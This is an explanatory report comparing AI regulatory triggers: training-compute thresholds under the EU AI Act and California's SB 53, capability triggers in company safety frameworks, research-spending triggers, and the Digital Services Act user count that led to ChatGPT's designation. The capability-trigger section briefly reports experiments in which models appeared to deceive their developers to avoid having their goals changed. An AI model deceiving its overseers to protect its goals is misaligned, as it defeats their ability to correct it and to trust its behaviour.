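# Triggering AI regulation by measured impact instead of capability or compute

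## What a regulatory trigger is and what it can measure

A regulatory trigger is the condition under which a legal duty or power applies. Nearly every field of law uses them. The Federal Reserve scrutinizes US banks more closely if they have at least $250 billion in assets, and the Fair Labor Standards Act exempts American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping duties. Legislators have so far based most triggers for artificial intelligence (AI) rules on the amount of computation that a developer uses to train a model. An alternative is to base them on effects that someone can measure after release, such as how many people use a model, or the harm and job losses it has caused.

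Suppose a company trains a large language model over one winter, tests it in spring and releases it in summer. A year later, fifty million people use it, and some have been harmed by following its advice. A trigger based on training compute could apply before training began, because the company budgets for compute in advance. A trigger based on test results could apply in the spring. One based on the number of users could apply only months after release, and one based on harm could apply only after people had been harmed and someone had recorded the harm and traced it to the model.

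The choice of trigger also changes which models the law covers. A small, cheap model that millions of people adopt may never meet the compute trigger. A model that is very good at breaking into computer networks but has only two hundred users may meet only the trigger based on test results. If a developer keeps its best model for internal use, there are no public users to count.

### Triggers, thresholds and proxies

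*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a rule in which officials compare a quantity with a fixed value and apply more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Here, "trigger" means the whole condition and "threshold" means only the fixed value. A legislature may need to raise the threshold as technology advances, or replace the quantity if it proves to be the wrong one to measure. The report recommends that laws allow for both changes.

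Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. The thresholds now in force are 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California. They apply to models that can competently do many distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many products. EU law calls these general-purpose AI models, and American documents usually call them foundation models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 58 percent of the legal and policy instruments in its sample impose provisions on general-purpose AI without defining it. Only two instruments, the EU's and South Korea's, pair a definition with a quantitative trigger. Their thresholds differ, so a model whose training compute falls between them counts as a systemic risk in the EU but is outside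 the class South Korea defines.

Laws usually rely on a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure than the one lawmakers care about. Training compute is the standard example. According to *The LLM Mirage* (2026), American officials worried about weapons and national security, but intent and context of use are harder to measure than compute, so a policy motivated by effects came to be triggered by an input. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, point out that such a proxy errs in both directions, since it can miss a misinformation bot that needs little compute and cover a climate model that needs a lot.

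User counts are also only a proxy for impact. Fifty million people asking a model for recipes may matter less than a few thousand landlords using one to screen tenants, and Bommasani and colleagues accept that impact depends on the type of use as well as the amount. Recorded harm is closest to the real concern, but officials learn about it last. Any fixed threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares this to a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which governments set even though driving at 66 is not meaningfully different.

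### Four families of quantity

Bommasani and colleagues sort the quantities that a trigger could use into four families and give an example of each from another field.

| What the trigger measures | Possible version for AI | Example from another field | When the figure is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US workplace-safety rules partly exempt firms with at most 10 employees from keeping injury logs | Before training |
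| Cost | Training compute | Clean Air Act permits for plants that emit, or could emit, 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant | Before training, as an estimate |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | A US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in accessible parts of children's products | After training |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Stricter EU duties for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users | After release |

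The Clean Air Act is an awkward example of cost, since it measures the tons of pollutant a plant releases. Its wording is still useful because it requires permits for plants with the *potential* to emit a set tonnage, which lets officials act on a projected effect before the pollution occurs.

The Californian authors consider the first family generally undesirable for AI. Small organisations can build hugely influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and a head count would miss them while catching large, established companies in other industries that are only trying AI out. The authors rate cost measures somewhat better but would not use training compute alone. California's legislators then combined the two families. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines a "large frontier developer" by both a compute threshold and annual revenue above $500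 million, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Revenue alone would be a poor guide to risk, but adding it to a compute trigger spares developers that could not afford the duties.

### Three tests of a good quantity

Determination time is the earliest moment at which anyone can know the quantity a trigger is based on. Bommasani and colleagues argue that it matters because companies can prepare if they know early that a law will cover them, and because some duties make no sense if companies learn late that they are covered. A developer that learns only after release that it has passed a threshold cannot go back and follow rules on how to handle its training data. Impact triggers cannot avoid this problem because impact cannot be measured before release, though better statistics may shorten the wait afterward.

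Measurability is partly a matter of how hard a thing is to count and partly of whether people agree on how to count it. An early proposal for an impact trigger shows the difficulty. In December 2023, during the last days of negotiation over the EU's AI Act, Stanford CRFM's *AI Act Compromise* (2023) set out a scheme with two tiers. (CRFM is Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models.) All commercial developers would disclose basic facts about their models. Those whose models had shown significant impact on society would also have to accept outside audits, test their models adversarially and report adverse events. The centre listed seven "surrogates for impact" that could decide who belonged in the upper tier:

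- customers or other entities paying for the model
- applications built on it
- high-risk applications built on it
- users across all those applications
- users across the high-risk ones
- high-risk areas, such as those listed in the AI Act, in which such applications operate
- queries sent to the model

According to Stanford CRFM, the number of paying customers is the only one of these figures that every provider would know directly. Officials could obtain the three high-risk figures if makers of high-risk applications had to register the models they use. The other three would require cooperation between developers and distributors, or active market surveillance. The use of open models, which anyone may download and run, is harder still to measure because the developer never sees most of it. Stanford CRFM suggested that application makers could declare the models they use, much as academic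 papers cite earlier work, so that an index could count them. The proposal left the value of the threshold to the EU's regulator, and it allowed for other measures if no satisfactory impact quantity was ready by 2025 or 2026.

The last test is external verifiability, which means that someone other than the company can check the figure. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York that let firms decide for themselves whether they were in scope, which risks nearly all of them deciding they are not. Outside laboratories can check test results by repeating the test. Organisations that run or monitor data centres could in principle verify compute, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Impact triggers can have the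 same problem wherever the company's own logs are the only record of use.

California law now includes these tests in slightly different words. Each year the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the Act's definitions, and it must consider how early a developer can know its status, how simple the determination is and whether others can verify it. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1, 2027 as the due date for the first recommendation. No one has yet proposed an impact trigger in California, but the law's preference for early answers would count against one.

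Other lawyers and researchers suggest further criteria. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, judge a definition by how closely it tracks risk, how well it resists circumvention, and how clear and flexible it is. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts about 98 statements in autumn 2024. Respondents generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, that different thresholds should use different metrics, and that some should be based on factors beyond the model itself. The researchers did not directly ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and they concede that this may have biased respondents towards approving of them.

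No single test determines which trigger is best. As a default, Bommasani and colleagues would choose the quantity that matches the aim of the rule. If a legislature wants to protect start-ups, it can exempt firms by size or revenue. If it wants to prevent misuse of a dangerous skill, it should use tests of that skill, and if it fears large-scale disruption from widespread adoption, it should look at impact. By that standard, they find triggers based on observed impact and on risk evaluations promising for safety policy. They caution that developers may not have the impact figures, especially for open models, and that governments have not yet built the means to collect them. The Stanford proposal had much the same problem eighteen months earlier.

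### Impact assessments, rules by use, and liability

Three other legal tools also deal with the effects of AI, and people easily confuse them with impact triggers.

An impact assessment is a document in which a company predicts the effects of a system before using it. *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, uses the original version of Colorado's SB 205 as its example. The essay grants that such assessments make some sense for narrow systems. A bank that trains a model on its old loan records may repeat past discrimination in new decisions, and pausing to check costs little compared with the project itself. The essay then imagines a dentist who asks a general-purpose model to help with invoices and within a minute receives a plan to reorganise the practice, including a new way of setting prices. The law would require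 the dentist to describe the model's purpose and intended uses in advance, but the dentist could only discover them by using it.

The essay opposes this whole family of laws, though a dentist arguably should not adopt such a plan without any check. But the essay objects to prediction, and an impact trigger requires none because it depends on a measured figure. Legislators can also combine the two tools, for instance by requiring an assessment only from companies whose systems have already passed a threshold of measured use.

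Rules by type of use attach duties to an activity such as hiring or lending. They bind a company from its first customer, without requiring a count of users or injuries. Wang and Barocas recommend that regulators choose their targets by "applications and consequences". A company knows on the first day that it is selling hiring software, but it learns the consequences later, if at all. Wang and Barocas would allow technical proxies only where rules based on applications and consequences are demonstrably impractical, where the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and where the benefits exceed the harms. Their main example is catastrophic harm, for which remedies after the event may come too late.

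Liability makes whoever is legally responsible for an injury compensate the victim. It needs no threshold, since one injured person is enough, but it does need a defendant whom a court will hold responsible. That is often hard to establish for general-purpose models, because developers cannot foresee most uses, and courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes people plan by phone. An impact trigger, once met, places duties on a company whether or not the company was at fault, and does not compensate victims. Arnold and colleagues regard liability as well suited to uncertain risks and discuss it separately from the question of which models a statute should cover.

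### Why "AGI" makes a poor trigger

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at the vast majority of mental tasks, but the term has no settled meaning, which makes it hard to use as a trigger for the strictest rules. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a 2023 dispute in which a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics largely agreed with the team about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence, and further testing could not have settled that.

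An essay in AI Snake Oil, a newsletter on the limits of AI, sorts definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into three kinds. The first is based on a system's inner workings, which are difficult to observe. The second is based on benchmark scores, which encourages developers to train for the benchmark. The third is based on effects on the world. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR's *AGI*, a short survey by an AI evaluation group, lists two more definitions of this kind: $100 billion in profits and 10 percent growth in world output.

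Economic definitions resemble impact triggers, and they too can be applied only after the effects have occurred. They also depend on more than the AI system itself. The AI Snake Oil essay argues that whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. Such a definition therefore describes the state of the world, although its users want to judge a single system. The essay also forecasts that economic effects will take decades to arrive, but its argument about definitions holds even if they arrive much faster. A count of one service's users is a much narrower measure, and an official can tie it to that service and to a particular duty.

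Economic definitions of AGI can also fail to capture the risks a safety law is meant to address. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that a system might qualify because it is useful at work, yet not pursue goals autonomously, which is the behavior that worries safety researchers. Dangerous skills in hacking or biology may also appear well before AGI, however it is defined.

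In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar nevertheless introduced a bill with similar wording and penalties of up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which is not yet law, defines the banned technology partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Their summary does not specify how many tasks the AI must perform at this level, or which humans it is compared with.

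A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft once included an AGI trigger: Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), traces the clause's revisions. By late 2024 journalists had reported a financial definition, under which AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems with the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. Applying this definition would still have required a forecast, because it referred to the ability to generate profits rather than to profits already earned. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Six months later the two companies appear to have dropped the clause. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft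 Partnership*, Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

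## Compute and capability triggers

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed compute trigger now in force, using compute as a proxy for capability. The heaviest duties fall on general-purpose AI models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials cannot easily observe these capabilities, so the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. A developer may try to show that its model lacks them despite exceeding the threshold.

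### From the first estimate to the duties

The procedure starts before training, when the developer estimates how much compute the run will use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways of doing this. One is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they will run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they will reach in practice. The other works for many large language models:

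C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceed the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 percent, so the true figure for the first model could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

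If the estimate passes the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure and the method behind it. Otherwise, the developer must keep tracking the model's compute, because further training counts toward the same total, even after release. Once a model is over the threshold, the developer must test it (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

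The developer can attach an argument that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, supported by actual or forecast test scores. The developer carries the burden of proof, and the stricter duties apply while the Commission decides. Promising good safeguards does not help, because the Commission still treats a risky model as risky if it has safeguards. If the Commission accepts the argument, the stricter duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria that include the model's reach.

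These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Commission uses a second, much lower compute figure to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its rule of thumb is that a model qualifies if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Compute is one of several indications, and the classification ultimately depends on what the model can do. For example, a chess program that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train is outside the definition because it can only play chess.

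### Thresholds in the American states and the unchanged EU figure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers a developer once it begins to train a model above the state's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework if its revenue in the previous year, including that of its affiliates, exceeded a set amount. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue therefore has lighter duties than its larger rivals, even if its model is as capable as theirs. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used the same compute threshold, but combined it with a training cost of more than $100 million.

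European governments have argued over the 10²⁵ threshold for more than a year. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. The Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold but has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

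The Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April it had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The EU amended the AI Act in July, but in September *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force.

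### The case for acting before release

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the best quantity available for deciding which models deserve a closer look. They rely partly on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors. Models that make fewer errors usually have more skills, some of which are dangerous. This relationship also makes the trigger harder to evade, because a developer that cuts its compute to stay under the threshold will normally end up with a weaker and less concerning model.

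Compute is also easy to calculate, and the companies that rent out chips could check the figure without seeing the developer's code. Because compute is closely tied to cost, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. Ten thousand of them running at half speed would take more than ten weeks to reach the EU threshold, so few organisations would reach it by accident.

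The strongest argument for a compute trigger is that it can apply before a model is released. A thief can steal a model before it has any customers, and a company can put it to risky use internally without ever releasing it. A duty to secure the model is of little use if it begins only after the model becomes popular. Developers also cannot always predict what a larger model will be able to do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way tests are scored, since an all-or-nothing test can hide gradual improvement. The article argues that all-or-nothing measures are still often the relevant ones, such as whether a self-driving car crashes or whether the answer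 to a mathematics problem is correct.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece in the AI newsletter Transformer, proposes a procedure for setting compute thresholds. A government would set the threshold just above the compute used for the current generation of models and require tests for dangerous skills on every larger model. If the next generation is harmless, the government would raise the threshold and repeat the process. Without such a threshold, every developer would have to run expensive tests on every new model, which many start-ups could not afford. The piece argues that user numbers and demonstrated impact are known too late to decide which models to test.

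This is a good argument for examining the largest models early, but it depends on dangerous skills appearing first in the models trained with the most compute. That has become less certain since 2024.

### What training compute misses

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Without further training, o1 did better on many tasks when it had more inference compute, which is the computation a model performs while answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, treat this as a basic problem for compute triggers. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. By mid-2025 nearly every leading developer had adopted o1's approach. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that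 answers in a single pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that reasons longer or tries many answers. The second model would be below even the EU's threshold.

Distillation has a similar effect. A developer trains a large "parent" model, then uses its outputs to train a smaller one, which inherits much of the parent's skill at far lower cost. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the parent does not count toward the smaller model's total. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, which also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. Applying that clause requires establishing which model was the parent, which may be hard for an outsider.

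Any fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as training becomes more efficient. The law journal article cites research finding that improvements in training methods for language models have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. At that rate, a skill that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in three years. Meanwhile, developers have been using about four times as much compute each year, so ordinary commercial models gradually pass a threshold meant for the most advanced ones. A regulator should lower the threshold to track a particular danger, but raise it to track the frontier. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the right direction is not obvious.

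Lawyers also have to decide what counts as training. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it makes several exceptions.

| Computation | Does it count in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters, in the main run or later | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
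| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during training | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Failed experiments whose results the developer discards | No |

Heim and Koessler would have counted only the compute used in the main training run. When they wrote, later fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan put the share of training compute used after the main run at 10 to 20 percent and expected it to grow. They also raise two questions that the table does not cover. If a model keeps learning from its users, does every conversation count as training? If a regulated model designs a much more efficient successor, should the law cover the successor even if its training compute falls below the trigger? A legislature could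 answer either question, but states might give different answers, and companies would have a reason to arrange their training around them.

Some dangerous models are small. MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, normally searches for molecules with low toxicity. When researchers reversed that goal, it produced tens of thousands of candidate poisons in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, tried to cover small, dangerous models by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. According to the law journal article, the compute needed to build a dangerous model in some fields may be too low for any threshold to be practical.

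Finally, training compute is a weak guide to how widely people use a model. Heim and Koessler expect more capable models to attract more users, so compute partly tracks use, but price and distribution also affect it. They suggest combining compute with user numbers to catch the most widely used models.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute triggers accept most of these defects but reply that compute should only decide which models to examine. In Heim and Koessler's scheme, a developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the government and study the model's risks. More precise tests then determine which safeguards the model needs in the long run. Precautions may apply from the start, but the developer should be able to drop them if they prove unnecessary.

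That is a convincing answer to the complaint that compute triggers catch harmless models. A company that has spent tens of millions of dollars on training can afford to send a notification and run some tests, and in the EU it can ask for an exemption. The answer is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody has to run the more precise test that would reveal the danger.

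The EU can fill that gap by designating such a model, but only if officials learn about it some other way. They have also postponed some of the groundwork. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal Commission document from early 2026 gave low priority to rules on the criteria for designation. Transformer suggests a broader filter that would also cover models that cost a certain amount to train or that match the capabilities of models above the threshold, but admits that this is "a bit of a fudge". Someone has to test a small model to know whether it matches a large one, and the main reason for having a compute threshold was to spare small developers such tests.

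### Capability triggers in company frameworks

The most developed capability triggers come from AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks that tie stronger safeguards to what a model can do. The company first names a dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. It then chooses tests for that capability and a level of performance that would be worrying. If the model reaches that level, the company must add safeguards before release, such as filters that block dangerous answers or tighter security around the model's parameters.

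A capability trigger addresses the actual concern more directly than a compute trigger, because it covers any model that shows a dangerous capability in testing, whatever its size. Safeguards can also match the danger, so a model that is good at hacking but knows little biology needs no protection against biological misuse.

The weak point of capability triggers is the tests, as Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 illustrates. The company applied stricter safeguards, which its policy reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had reached that threshold, only that it could no longer rule this out. Caution was reasonable, but the case shows that the tests could confirm that a weak model was below the threshold more reliably than they could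 determine whether a strong one had reached it. An outside regulator applying the same threshold would have had to decide what to do about an inconclusive result.

A passing test result can also become outdated, because developers and users may later find better ways to prompt a model or connect it to new tools. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. For some dangers, researchers have not agreed on what to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to experiments in which models appeared to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed. Experts disagree about whether such results predict what models will do outside the laboratory. If the behavior does emerge, it will probably do so during training, when it is hardest to assess.

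Companies also choose which capabilities to assess in their own models, design many of the tests, interpret the results and decide when to release the model. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow their frameworks, which must describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law lets each company decide how high to set those thresholds. A developer that sets a demanding threshold may therefore take on more legal risk than one that sets a lax one.

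A deeper problem with writing capability triggers into law, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding one would bring it under regulation. The public currently depends on large developers for most of what it knows about these risks, so such a law could leave everyone knowing less. A compute trigger avoids this problem because it applies whether or not the developer runs any tests. This is perhaps the best reason to keep the two triggers in sequence, with compute determining who must test and the results determining which safeguards are required.

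### Triggering on the developer's research budget

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the company rather than the model. Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and suggest a law could instead use spending on compute, or a combination of the two. Because planned spending counts, the trigger can apply before a company finishes its first model, which keeps the main advantage of a compute trigger.

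Ball and Ramakrishnan reject triggers based on models for the reasons above, and because some risks do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, which a foreign government could steal and use to build its own models. The developer might also hire a saboteur, or combine dozens of small models, each far below any compute threshold, into one system. A law could in principle use a compute trigger to impose company-wide duties, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a sensible intermediate step. SB 53, passed a few months after their paper, comes close to this.

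Their first objection to triggers based on use is that they apply too late, after a model has been trained. If training has made the model deceptive, the businesses that use it are unlikely to notice or correct the problem, and may be among its victims. Their second objection is the burden on ordinary users. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI materially affected access to jobs, loans and similar opportunities. Read literally, it might have required a small firm to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. That problem comes from the bill's broad wording, and a narrower law on hiring software would largely avoid it. The objection about deception applies to any law that puts the duties on users.

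A company-level trigger also avoids the question of when a model is new. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a law that requires a report on each new model must define which changes make a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require companies to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found in any of their systems, with extra reports before especially risky decisions. They compare this to banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug law, by contrast, can focus on individual products because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

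The proposal has its own measurement problems. A company could split its research among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such a scheme would be obvious. They say less about what counts as AI research. A large technology company could dispute whether a new data centre, or a team improving its search engine, counts toward the total, as developers now dispute what counts as training.

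Like a compute trigger, a spending trigger can also miss widely used products. A company could build one on someone else's open model, reach hundreds of millions of people and spend far less than $1 billion on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan are mainly concerned with the novel risks of the most advanced systems, so this case is outside their aim, but a legislature worried about widespread reliance on AI would need another trigger. They acknowledge that if cheaper models behind the frontier become able to help people build biological weapons, a law aimed at a handful of big spenders will not reach most of the developers of such models. Strict rules on who may possess or use these models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close international cooperation. They recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, but say they have no very good answer to how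 the law should treat these models.

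## User counts under the Digital Services Act and the designation of ChatGPT

The EU already has a law whose strictest duties depend on how many people use a service. The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in October 2022, governs online intermediaries, meaning businesses that carry, store or help people find information that others provide. Its basic duties apply to all intermediaries. Further duties apply to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and the strictest apply only to "very large" platforms and search engines. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot in this top tier, as Hajdari reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

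### From a user count to stricter duties

To be designated under the Act, a service must fit the definition of an online platform or an online search engine and average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act calls these users "active recipients", meaning anyone who posts material or sees what others have posted on a platform, or who enters a query and sees results on a search engine. People count even if they never click, comment or buy anything, as the law firm A&L Goodbody explains in *Zalando v Commission* (2025).

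The service averages its monthly figures over six months. This smooths out seasonal peaks, but for a growing service the average is lower than current use. If a new service has 10 million users in January and gains 10 million every month, it has 60 million in June, but its six-month average is 35 million.

Since February 2023, services have calculated their own average user counts and published them at least every six months. The Commission and national authorities can ask a service how it calculated its figure.

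The threshold of 45 million users is about a tenth of the EU's population. The Commission must adjust it if the population changes by at least 5 percent from its 2020 level, but by October 2025 the population had grown by only 2.7 million, according to the European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). The AI Act has no such rule for updating its compute threshold.

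A service that passes the threshold does not take on the stricter duties automatically. The Commission must first designate it, and it may rely on the published average or on any other information it has. The service then has four months to comply. The main duties, as the European Commission's *Very large online platforms and search engines* lists them, are to:

- assess the systemic risks linked to the service, including risks to elections, children and mental health, and reduce them
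- undergo an independent audit at least once a year
- set up an internal compliance function
- share data with regulators and with vetted outside researchers
- keep a public archive of advertisements
- offer a version of any recommender system that does not profile the user

Losing a designation takes longer than gaining one, because the Commission ends it only when the service has stayed below 45 million users for a full year. This matters to services near the threshold, such as the gaming platform Roblox, which declared 46.6 million users in 2026. Under this rule, the Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a pornographic site, in May 2025, and the extra duties lapsed four months later, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

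The Commission can designate a service quickly when its type is not in doubt. Shein, a fashion retailer, opened its EU site to outside sellers in June 2023 and reported 108 million monthly users in February 2024. The Commission designated it two months later. Temu, another marketplace, began operating in the EU in April 2023, and the Commission designated it in May 2024. The Commission cites both cases as evidence that the procedure is fast and effective. Enforcement has been much slower. The Commission fined Temu €200 million in May 2026, about two years after designating it, for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. PPC Land notes that the Act sets no deadline for concluding such proceedings.

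### ChatGPT passes the threshold

OpenAI publishes a figure for "ChatGPT search", the features that look things up on the web, and not for ChatGPT as a whole.

| Period | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as of 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.2 times |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 times |
| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 times |
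| Six months to March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 times |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 times |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. In spring 2025 the average was slightly below the 45 million trigger. But use had nearly quadrupled since the previous report, so the number for March alone was probably above the trigger.

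OpenAI published the 120.4 million figure on 22 October 2025. The figure was clearly above the threshold, but *ChatGPT could be included in platforms subject to DSA*, a report by the Brussels news service Agence Europe, still called designation hypothetical because ChatGPT was not strictly a search tool. The Commission said it was assessing the information. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reported that the Commission hoped to finish in the first quarter of 2026 and that, according to a Commission source, the decision was moving towards a formal designation.

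The quarter ended without a designation. On 10 April a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI's numbers were above the threshold and said officials had to decide on a "case-by-case basis" whether the Act covered large language models (GDN Online and PYMNTS 2026). OpenAI published its next average user count, about 159 million, on 27 April, while the Commission was still working on the classification (Brandstätter 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*).

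The European Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August, along with Roblox and the discussion site Reddit. All three must comply with the added duties by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. That is more than fourteen months after OpenAI first reported a user count above the threshold, and the Commission spent over ten of those months deciding how to classify ChatGPT.

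### Is a chatbot a search engine?

The Act defines an online search engine as an intermediary service through which users can search, in principle, all websites by entering a query on any subject. The query can be a keyword, a phrase, a voice request "or other input", and the service can return results "in any format", according to the text quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. This wording fits a chatbot fairly well, since users type questions and the chatbot can answer with a paragraph containing links.

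The lawyers Mathias Vermeulen and Laureline Lemoine made this argument in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain access to the web. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), they add that OpenAI has since built search fully into ChatGPT and people can make it their browser's default search engine.

ChatGPT is difficult to classify because it also does much that is not search. It can draft a letter or discuss a divorce using only what the model learned in training. The DSA covers services that pass on other people's information, and text that a model composes for one user does not easily fit that description. Officials therefore had to decide whether live search was a separate service or part of a larger one. Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA* raised this question soon after OpenAI published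 its October figure.

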